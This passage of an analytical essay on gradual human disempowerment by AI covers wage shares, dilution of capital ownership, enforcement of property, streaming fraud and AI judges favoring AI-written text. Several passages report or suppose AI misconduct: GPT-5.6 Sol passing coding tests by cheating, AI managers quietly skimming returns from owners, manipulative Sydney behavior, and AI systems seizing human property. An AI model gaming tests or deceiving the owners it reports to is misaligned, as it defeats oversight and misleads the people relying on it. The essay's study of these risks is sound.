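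Suppose total wages are 100, which is what it would cost to replace all workers with compute. If income from compute is also 100, labor receives half of all income. If income from compute grows to 900, labor receives 10 percent, and if it grows to 9,900, labor receives 1 percent. Wages haven't fallen, but they no longer grow with the economy. Wages for the supplementary work that people keep are limited in the same way, because companies would automate that work if it cost more than the compute to replace it.

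Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. The computer total rests on a 2023 estimate and must have grown since. On these figures, 8 billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing capacity of the world's computers. Compute would have to double about 16 to 23 times before labor's share fell to half under the formula. An AI system might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job, so this is not a forecast.

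Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before this kind of AI existed. He imagines a few workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as people used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, moving them would raise total output. But he assumes a competitive economy, which already uses everyone efficiently, so their wages outside must be at least as high as their old wages.

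The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone also needs land. Suppose a worker and a field together produce 10, and the worker keeps 7 after paying rent of 3. If a data center company then offers 9 for the field, the zone has to match that to keep it, which leaves only 1 for the worker. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He writes, "We own these other factors just as we own labor", but many people own no land, while everyone starts with some labor of their own.

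Restrepo's result can be consistent with the rise and later collapse in wages that Kulveit and colleagues describe, an idea inspired by Korinek and Suh's 2024 simulations. Restrepo compares the future with an economy without AI, while the collapse is a fall from a later peak. A wage that tripled and then halved would still be above its starting level.

Restrepo's model allows for sudden wage losses during the transition. If compute is the main constraint, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm takes over a task as soon as it works, wages can suddenly rise or fall. Workers whose last scarce task becomes automatable are certain to take a pay cut at that moment. Workers' gains as a group do little for them unless others share those gains.

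Other models do not assume that machines can do everything. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), output combines cognitive and physical work, and at least one essential kind of physical work remains impossible to automate. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard assumption about how easily one input can replace another, labor's share of output then settles at a constant, β, instead of falling to zero. If β is 0.3, workers receive 30 percent of output however much compute there is, and a tenfold increase in cognitive work would raise both output and wages about fivefold.

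The constant share depends on that formula. If cognitive work could replace physical work more easily, labor's share would still shrink toward zero as compute grew, and if replacement were harder, it would rise toward 100 percent. The larger disagreement is about robots, because Restrepo assumes that AI-controlled machines can eventually do any physical task at a finite cost. His model therefore has no essential task that only humans can ever do.

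*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI work will be the bottleneck. If companies expand the work of AI agents without enough human oversight, the result is "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but damages the economy's capital. For example, a company might buy a thousand cheap engineering designs that all pass an automated test, and discover the faults only after building from them. Counterfeit utility is proxy failure across a whole economy, and it is plausible because AI models cheat on coding tests. The paper concludes that people will still be needed to direct, verify and take responsibility for what machines do. But the need for checking protects wages only if buyers care enough about hidden faults to pay for the checks, and only if people remain better or cheaper at checking than other AI systems. If AI systems overtake people at checking, verification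 becomes another task for machines, as in Restrepo's account.

### What the 2026 data show

American data for 2026 show a record low in the labor share and a boom in AI investment, but no collapse in work or consumer spending. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that a second estimate raised this to 4.3 percent. Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment grew 37.4 percent in information processing equipment, 9.6 percent in software and 7.5 percent in research and development.

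A machine-directed economy would show up in investment, but these figures aren't evidence of one. Human managers still approve the data centers, largely because they expect to sell AI services to companies and households. In the first estimate, consumer spending grew at 3.8 percent, slightly faster than GDP. In the two-part economy, it would have lagged far behind GDP.

Some signs suggest that AI is competing with people for scarce resources. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that computer prices, after falling for decades, rose at a rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. It also cites reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, a shortage it says has been made worse by the deportation of many workers. Investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, it adds.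 Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, which Rainey attributes to data centers squeezing out home building and Boston 25 News attributes to high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates. The National Memo reports that most analysts believe it has, but expresses uncertainty about that view.

The job figures give little support to claims of mass replacement. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, although over the year to the third quarter output rose by 2.3 percent and hours worked by only 0.2 percent. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 7.5 million job openings in September and 1.6 million layoffs, little changed from August. About 3.4 million people quit their jobs, more than in August, and people seldom quit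 when they expect to have trouble finding work. These national totals could still hide heavy losses in particular occupations or among young workers.

The labor share is harder to interpret. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes its long decline to weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. The share can also fall while pay rises, if output rises faster. Over the year, hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Small quarterly changes mean little because the figures are revised. The bureau first reported a labor share of 52.9 percent for the second quarter, but must have later raised that figure, since the record low is now 53.0 percent.

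Consumer spending has begun to grow faster than wages. FRED's figures imply that it rose by 6.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, while The National Memo reports that the total wage bill rose by 4.2 percent. The National Memo suggests that some households are saving less and that richer ones are spending their stock market gains. The spending data don't identify who is buying, so this remains an inference. If it is correct, consumer spending could stay near 68 percent of GDP for years while wages funded less of it, and people who own no shares would lose their influence over production long before the total showed it.

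## Owning wealth without controlling it

People whose wages fall can keep their influence if they own the machines. An owner without a job still receives profits, rents and interest, and can spend them as she likes. Tom Davidson makes this point against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he describes as very rough.

Davidson considers what would happen to the money AI systems earn. If they receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do receive wages, competition may keep them near subsistence, because companies can quickly make more computing power and run more copies of the AI systems. If AI wages stay well above subsistence, governments can tax away more than half and give the money to people.

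An AI system earns a subsistence income when its earnings only cover the cost of running it. Suppose a copy of the system does work worth $100 a day and costs $10 a day to run. As long as it can charge more than $10, someone can profit by running another copy and charging less. Once the price falls to $10, the copy's whole income goes to the owners of power plants and chip factories to pay for electricity and chips, and the AI system saves nothing.

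Davidson also doubts that competition would turn AI systems into owners. A company can let AI make every decision without oversight and still pay the profits to human shareholders. He expects economic power to stay with humans but end up with a small number of them, since many people own little or no capital.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge expects humans' share of capital to shrink toward zero, even if they start with all of it and nobody uses force. They might still live better than today's billionaires. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

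The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Millidge's argument depends on independent AI systems that keep what they earn, and he thinks businesses have little economic incentive to build these rather than systems that follow instructions. He expects them to appear anyway, through mistakes, research, malice or a slow drift toward autonomy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay replied that his comparison with aristocrats would fail if AI were reliably aligned. It would be as if aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching the aristocracy.

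### What happened to the aristocrats

David Duvenaud, who coauthored *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the same example in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He says that English aristocrats mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up a little poorer in absolute terms.

British records support only part of this story. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) uses all the available probate valuations, which are official estimates of wealth at death, for hereditary peers. Their average wealth did not decline, in absolute or relative terms, during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, although historians have often blamed the aristocracy's decline on its dependence on land, its disdain for commerce and the falling value of farmland from the 1870s. Serious decline began only with the Second World War,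 though the arrival of much richer businessmen among the peers had hidden some earlier decline between the wars.

A later study by the same researchers, *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024), dates the start of the decline to after the First World War and finds no link between aristocratic wealth and farmland prices. According to *The British aristocracy*, an article about their research in The Conversation, peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million. Part of that fall may reflect tax avoidance, and the valuations leave out wealth that families kept in settlements.

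The gap between old and new peerages disappeared, though businessmen who became peers should have stayed ahead if attachment to land had ruined the aristocrats. Bond and Morton put more weight on postwar politics and taxation than on anything specific to landowners. But their records begin in 1858, decades after industrialization started, so we can't tell from them how far landowners had already fallen behind the first industrialists. Peers' share of national wealth could also have shrunk while their average wealth held steady, because the number of other rich people was growing. Millidge may be right about the relative decline, but these data provide little evidence that poor investment caused it.

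Wealthy families in general lost their advantage slowly. Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, studied the wealth at death of 21,618 people with rare surnames. When they compared fathers with their children, the elasticity of wealth between generations was 0.43 to 0.50, so if one father was 10 percent richer than another, his child was on average 4 to 5 percent richer. When they followed whole groups of surnames, the elasticity was 0.70 to 0.75. They think the estimates differ because wealth reflects both luck, which families don't pass on, and an underlying social status, which they mostly do.

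The difference adds up over generations. If a family starts out 100 times as wealthy as a typical one, then with an elasticity of 0.45, its descendants four generations later are only about 1.2 times as wealthy as a typical family. With an elasticity of 0.75, they are still more than 4 times as wealthy.

The study's rich surnames included those of bankers, such as Rothschild, and its earliest valuations left out land, so it is not a study of the aristocracy. It may also be a poor guide to an automated economy, where the education, connections and ability that may have helped these families stay rich might be less useful. Being four times as rich as average is also not enough to give someone control of a country.

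Commenters on the LessWrong copy disagreed about whether the example supports Millidge's argument. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the dynasties that survived and forget the French royal family and the Qing. Both were discussing how some people lost power to others, which isn't a loss for humanity as a whole. Similarly, *Where Is the Middle Class?* (Cummins, 2021) found that wealth in twentieth-century Britain moved from the top 1 percent to the rest of the top 20 to 30 percent, while most people still died with nothing.

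### Dilution

An owner can get richer and still lose most of her share of the economy. Suppose her assets grow by 5 percent a year while the economy grows by 30 percent. After 20 years, she is about 2.7 times as rich, but the economy is 190 times as large, so her share is about 1.4 percent of what it was. If she instead owned the same fraction of everything, including each new company, and saved as much as other owners, her share would not fall.

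Millidge doubts that anyone can own such a slice. In a technological revolution, most growth comes from new companies, while index funds mostly hold established, publicly listed ones. The founders of fast-growing companies may also need so little outside money that they keep most of the business. This second point applies less to AI so far, because data centers and chips have required enormous investment.

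Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also worry about access. They report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. They attribute the rise largely to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets, which small investors find hard to value. If an index fund returned 20 percent a year while all capital grew by 30 percent a year, an investor who put everything in the fund would see her share of all capital fall to about a fifth of its initial level after 20 years.

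Owners also don't capture all the value their capital makes possible. A landlord knows roughly what a field will yield to a farmer, so he can charge nearly all of it as rent, but he doesn't know what a factory there would earn. If the factory earns 100 and competition with other landlords holds the rent to 12, the factory's owner keeps 88 and can soon buy fields of his own. Millidge thinks independent AI systems could build up capital in the same way, and that losing even 1 percent this way would eventually dilute human owners' share to almost nothing.

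If some of the return on people's capital leaks to AI systems, how fast the human share of wealth falls depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people own everything at first, 1 percent of the return leaks, and everybody reinvests all they receive. With continuous growth, the human share halves only after total wealth has doubled 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10^30. Physical limits would surely stop growth first. But Millidge guesses that incumbents in past revolutions captured less than half of the new value. If half of the return leaks, the human share halves with every two doublings of total wealth and is about 3 percent after ten.

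### Delegation

An investor who owns a small stake in every company protects her share of total wealth but has little say in how any of them is run. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this problem famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which described large American companies with many scattered shareholders and managers who ran the business largely as they chose.

Suppose an investor owns a millionth of each of a thousand companies. Checking one company's management would cost her $10,000 and would raise the company's value by $50 million by exposing waste. Her share of that gain is $50, so she doesn't check. An investor who owned more than 0.02 percent of the company would profit even if she paid for the check alone. Spreading investments widely, the best defense against dilution, therefore makes delegation riskier.

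Millidge argues that owners' power is mostly limited to stopping the worst abuses, because managers know far more about a company and concentrate on it. He expects AI managers to widen this gap by working faster, processing more information and coordinating better with one another. People might then become unable to regain control while they still owned nearly everything.

A dishonest manager wouldn't need to take much each year. If the owner of a broad slice of the economy earned 28 percent a year instead of 30, her share of the economy would shrink by more than a quarter in 20 years. Her wealth would still have grown 139-fold, so, like Christiano's misled investors, she would have little reason to suspect anything.

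AI could also make checking cheaper. If the $10,000 check cost $10, even someone who owned a millionth of the company would gain by paying for it. Davidson expects truthful AI assistants to tell owners what is in their interests, which would help only if the assistants were in fact truthful. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol passed some coding tests by cheating, and an AI manager judged on reported profit would have similar opportunities to cheat. An auditor built on the same model might share the manager's faults.

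Davidson also tried to build the strongest scenario in which AI systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and found it more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. People who hand over the most decisions to AI get ahead, adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and choose assistants that play down the long-term dangers. Some careful investors keep their shares for a time, but they have to rely on the same flawed systems, and their numbers dwindle. Davidson doubts that this partial misalignment would last, since people would have millions of AI systems working on alignment for years.

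### Enforcement

A share certificate is worth something only if courts and police will enforce it. Duvenaud imagines a small group of people who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but who produce nothing and decide nothing in it. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose even a small rent, and he thinks people might live in luxury for a long time. The risk of losing that income grows when land or energy becomes scarce. A government might then see a family's acre as an indecent luxury, when the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings.

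In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks economists too readily assume that human property rights would survive. If the law lets AI systems own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital, because they will be the best investors. If it doesn't, they will find it hard to trade and will lack the stake in the legal system that some writers want to give them. He adds that rich groups with little power have often had their wealth taken, and that AI systems could seize human property while still respecting each other's.

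A person or an AI system would have to command the force behind such a seizure. If automated police obeyed the courts, a retired teacher's shares could be as safe as a billionaire's. If they obeyed a few officials, her property would depend on those officials' goodwill. If they obeyed no human, nobody's property would be secure. Davidson is most confident that the leaders of governments and AI companies would keep their power, because he can't see how they would lose control of truthful, aligned AI systems. His argument is less reassuring for everyone else, and he accepts that there is a real risk they would lose power.

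### Control by a few people or by nobody

Even if the courts protect every owner, Trammell and Patel argue that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They believe he was wrong about the past. Extra tools were of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this check on inequality because machines would no longer need workers.

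High returns also magnify the effect of differences in saving. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one saves 90 percent of its investment income while the other saves 70 percent. After 50 years, the family that saves more is about 1.6 times as rich as the other if both earn 5 percent a year, and about 11 times as rich if both earn 30 percent.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for public shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and the poorer half hold roughly half their wealth in real estate, mostly homes that would contribute nothing to an automated economy. Even if everyone saved equally and earned the same returns, the coefficient for income might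 settle around 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this assumes the economy will end up at an extreme. Capital's share of income could rise to 70 or 80 percent and stay there. For it to approach 100 percent, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or the return on new capital must exceed its costs forever. Those costs could be high. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because better hardware comes out, and savers want 3 percent for waiting, new capital must always earn more than 33 percent a year.

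Mowshowitz says he would happily let other people own galaxies if he and his family could live long, rich lives in peace. Like many critics of inequality, he worries more about wealth turning into political power. He mainly objects that Trammell and Patel ask how people would divide the wealth without first showing that people would still have it.

A Gini coefficient measures how unequally wealth is distributed, so it can't show whether a few people control the economy or nobody does. If a thousand families owned everything and decided in detail what the machines did, giving their shares to everyone else would spread real power. But everyone on Earth might instead hold an equal share of an economy that no person or group could redirect, and then trading shares would change little beyond who received the dividends.

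Davidson guesses that if AI is aligned, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He argues that only a few dozen people would need to cooperate to prevent it, and that each would have a reason to keep agreements because they would deal with one another repeatedly. That reasoning is weaker if one of them can win outright. Trammell and Patel warn that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, after which it would need others' cooperation much less.

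### Which remedy fixes which problem

Wider share ownership, taxes on AI income or capital, and limits on what AI systems may own would each help with some of these problems but not others.

| Remedy | Dilution | Delegation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider share ownership | Helps people who own little or hold the wrong assets | Can weaken oversight by scattering shares | Gives more people a reason to defend property rights |
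| Taxes on AI income or capital | Can offset it | No direct effect | Work only if the state can collect them |
| Limits on AI-owned assets | Stop wealth from leaking to AI systems | Little effect, because managers need not own anything | Deny AI systems resources, but also a stake in property law |

To widen ownership, Trammell and Patel suggest helping small savers pool their money so that they earn the same returns as large investors. They would also make it easier for fast-growing companies to list their shares, or harder for them to stay private. Governments could tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child at birth. A pooled fund that voted all its members' shares together could restore some oversight of companies, although its members would have to watch the fund's managers.

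The number of tax proposals was growing by June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla wanted drastic tax cuts for workers, while Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted wealth taxes. Other ideas included taxes on computing power and on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A tax can greatly reduce dilution. In the earlier example, half of the return on human capital went to AI systems and the human share fell toward zero. If the government took half of all AI income and people invested the proceeds, the human share would settle at two thirds.

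Collecting the tax is harder. Trammell and Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, but they expect capital to become even more mobile when factories don't need local workers. Higher returns would also let investors shift their capital faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so she sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, she needs about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other. At 100 percent, she needs a year at most. Land can't be moved, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so taxing them alone would do little to limit inequality.

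Albrecht points out that even if a tax had the same rate everywhere, people could still avoid it by saving less. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means capital has to earn 8 percent before tax. Companies then buy fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it applies much less to people who no longer earn any.

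Millidge would prevent AI systems from copying themselves, trading or supporting themselves independently of people, while still allowing AI agents to do short, supervised tasks. That would keep AI systems from accumulating their own wealth. But an AI manager can make every decision in a company without owning any shares, so the company that Davidson describes, with human shareholders and no human oversight, would comply with a ban on AI ownership. Millidge also suggests requiring human supervision, or at least systems that people can audit and control. That addresses delegation more directly, but people who approve a thousand decisions a day without understanding them have little control.

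## Popularity and cultural standing

People without wealth can still have influence if others listen to them. Plays, chart positions, citations and follower counts serve as signs that an audience valued something. They also serve as signs of influence, because a singer with millions of listeners can change more minds than one with only a few.

Influence and popularity don't always go together. Scientists may cite a paper mainly to correct it, in which case it has influence but few admirers. A writer may have a million followers who love her work but reach almost none of them if a platform stops showing them her posts.

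### Popularity before AI

Popularity was a loose guide to quality long before AI. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) described an online music market called Music Lab. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in this group. They randomly divided the other participants among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero. These participants also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

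The eight worlds produced different hits, so popularity did not depend only on quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people who chose independently. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

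"Quality" here means only what these visitors picked when they couldn't see anyone else's choices. Salganik and colleagues suspect influence is much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. The luck here also differs from the random noise that makes top companies' profits overstate their value to customers, because an early lucky download attracts more downloads.

Music Lab showed visitors accurate download counts, but a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), inverted the popularity ranking. The actual popularity of most songs then shifted toward their false rank, though the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false ranking weakened the connection between appeal and popularity. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, so it probably harmed listeners as well as the better bands.

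*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can eventually overtake a more popular one if enough people choose it regardless of its popularity and others follow them. Suppose 10 percent of listeners always pick the better of two songs and everyone else copies a random earlier listener. The better song's share then approaches 100 percent however far behind it started, because copying leaves the shares unchanged on average, while each independent choice raises the better song's share. A fairly small minority who judge for themselves can therefore keep a chart roughly accurate, given time.

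### Songs made by AI

AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10 percent of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer when it began counting them in January 2025, and 18 percent by April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that they exceeded half of all uploads at their peak in June 2026. In October, Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated uploads a day.

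Few people listen to AI tracks. They get between 1 and 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026) gives a fraud rate of 8 percent for the whole catalog. If AI tracks get 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those are fake, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.45 percent of all streams. On the same figures, AI tracks account for about a third of fraudulent plays, so most streaming fraud on Deezer uses other music.

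Listening figures for AI music may be low for reasons other than dislike. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners are less likely to find them. The tracks are also new, while listeners have decades of older music to choose from, and most new songs by humans probably get few plays too. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its detection tool to other companies.

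Many people have AI music in their playlists without realizing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of the roughly 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. AI tracks could still be a very small share of the songs people brought with them. If a typical newcomer brought 500 songs and AI tracks were spread evenly among them, one AI song in every 600 would be enough to produce the 57 percent figure.

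Listeners would struggle to pick out these tracks by ear. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97 percent of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing required identifying all three correctly, people did worse than random guessing, which would succeed one time in eight. Human authorship is therefore an omitted attribute, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, wherever nobody labels the music.

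AI could also search much harder for content that spreads. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies have already made content more addictive by testing versions of it on users, and expect AI systems to find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. El and Zou's experiment provided a small example, as one model's posts became more popular when more of them contained invented figures. However, Deezer believes that most people who upload AI music want to commit fraud, which doesn't require the songs to appeal to anyone.

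### Plays without listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, earned more than $8 million in royalties from plays that nobody heard. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), he used software to play his songs through thousands of fake accounts between 2017 and 2024. From about 2018, he worked with the head of an AI music company to produce hundreds of thousands of songs. In April 2023, his songs received 81 million streams through YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalog received 9.3 million.

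AI mattered to the scheme mainly because it supplied so many songs. Smith wrote in 2018 that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. A billion plays spread over ten songs would be 100 million each, which any service would notice, but spread over 200,000 songs they would be 5,000 each.

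Streaming services divide a shared pool of royalties in proportion to plays. Suppose one month's pool is $1 million and people play songs 100 million times, so each play earns one cent. If bots add 5 million plays, each play earns about 0.95 cents. A musician with 1,000 real plays loses 48 cents, while the owner of the bots collects nearly $48,000. Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible and asked for probation. They may be right about that harm, which would help explain why the scheme could run for seven years.

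Smith pleaded guilty in March to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had sought at least 46 months. Smith also had to forfeit about $8.1 million. NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat* reports that he had run as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

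Smith made money without gaining any cultural standing. His play counts did not measure what people valued, and his songs changed nobody's taste. This was proxy failure in a business that still depended on people, because human subscribers and the advertisers trying to reach them funded the royalty pool.

Fake plays aimed at a few songs could do more to change what people hear. In the two-song example, if bots always play the worse song, the better song's share settles at f/(f + b), where f is the fraction of plays from independent listeners and b is the fraction from bots. If f is 10 percent and b is 5 percent, the better song gets two thirds of the plays. If b rises to 20 percent, it gets one third, even though people still account for 80 percent of all plays, because most of them are copying. Services watch for sudden rises in a single song's plays, as Smith knew, which gives the charts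 some protection.

### AI models as judges

A bot only has to register a play, but language models can also make judgments that used to require a person, such as which product to buy or which paper to accept. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favor text written by other models. Jan Kulveit, lead author on the gradual disempowerment paper, was a coauthor.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes data from an earlier study of 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human version and a model's version, and saw each pair in both orders. Averaged over all combinations of writer and judge, the models picked the model-written version about 78 percent of the time for products, 61 percent for abstracts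 and 63 percent for films.

The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time, so the models weren't just picking the writing that people would consider better.

The order of the two texts also had a strong effect. In the runs where this was recorded, a typical judge chose by position on about 40 percent of the items. Because every pair appeared in both orders, these choices pull the results toward 50 percent, so the preference for model-written text may be stronger than it appears in the averages.

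Żatuchin then checked whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be none. The study could not reliably detect an advantage smaller than about 3.4 points. A preference that all the models share is in one way worse for human writers than self-preference, because writers can't avoid it by switching to a different model. The judges included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and much newer models may choose differently.

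Laurito and colleagues worry that AI assistants will favor AI agents, and people who write with AI, over everyone else. An earlier version of their paper, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), describes this as discrimination against humans in general. A seller could avoid it by having a model rewrite her product description, but she might then lose human customers. If 36 percent of people and 86 percent of AI shoppers (the middle of the range above) choose the version written by GPT-4, that version gets half of all sales once AI shoppers make 28 percent of purchases. Beyond that point, sellers have a reason to abandon the descriptions most people prefer, even though people still make most of the purchases.

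### Ideas and their human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Recipes, currencies and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but even these needed living people to hold them and pass them on. Communities with very destructive ideas tended to lose out to other communities, and their ideas usually disappeared with them. They argue that if AI systems can create, select and spread ideas, a destructive idea could survive even after the people it ruined are gone.

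This limit was probably real but weak. Suppose each believer converts b people a year for T years. The idea grows as long as bT is greater than 1. If each believer converts two people a year, the idea can ruin its followers after one year and still spread. It dies out only if it ruins them within six months. Printing and the internet had already weakened the limit before AI by making it easier to convert people quickly.

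Many harmful practices also leave people able to pass them on. Foot-binding injured Chinese girls for centuries, but the communities that practiced it survived. The limit also did little to protect outsiders, since an ideology of conquest can strengthen the group that holds it while destroying its neighbors. The limit's effect is easiest to see in extreme cases such as the Shakers, an American religious group that required celibacy, had to rely on converts, and has almost died out. An ideology hostile to all human life would have faced the same difficulty, and Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI hosts could remove that difficulty.

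Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users and journalists made Sydney famous, and their accounts of it became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1. The researchers consider the harm small. People also did much of the spreading, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behavior, so Sydney has not escaped human control.

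They also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but matters less, and compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists in these cultures combine traditional methods with modern tools, and digital media have spread cultural knowledge and strengthened ties between tribes. These cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. Growth in culture, as in the economy, could hide this kind of relative disempowerment.

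The comparison describes the outcome better than how it would come about. Indigenous peoples lost their influence largely through conquest, disease and the seizure of their land, and governments deliberately suppressed their languages and ceremonies. But the comparison fits the claim about hosts in one respect, because settlers could spread their own culture without Indigenous people's help. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the milder outcome is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas.

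### Wanting what the measure rewards

People may also adjust to a measure by coming to want whatever it rewards. Neth discusses what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture", in which a simplified metric replaces a person's richer values and distorts them. In Neth's example, a university department uses its number of publications as a proxy for successful research, and its members flood journals with variations of the same paper. They might do this reluctantly at first, but after ten years of promotions and praise, some might sincerely believe that success means a long list of publications.

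Suppose a researcher's satisfaction is (1 − a)G + aM, where G is the significance of her work, M is her publication score and a is how far the metric has captured her values. Over ten years, G falls from 10 to 4 and M rises from 10 to 20. Her satisfaction falls from 10 to 4 if a is 0 throughout, but rises from 10 to 20 if a is 1. She feels better off whenever a is above 0.375, even though the significance of her work has fallen by the same amount.

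A survey that found researchers happy with publication counts would prove little, because the researchers might have adapted to a bad measure. One way to check is to look at preferences that the measure has not influenced, such as those of the Music Lab participants who never saw the download counts. Another is to ask people what they wanted before the measure arrived, or whether they still endorse their new preferences after learning how they acquired them. Such comparisons would become harder if nearly everyone got their news and entertainment from AI systems that pursued the same measure.

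Someone who comes to love jazz because her friends play it has probably gained something, so not every change of taste is capture. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture largely shapes what people want, but think it still makes sense to ask how different cultures affect people's welfare. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in value capture, but points out that metrics help people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure.

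### Labels and payment

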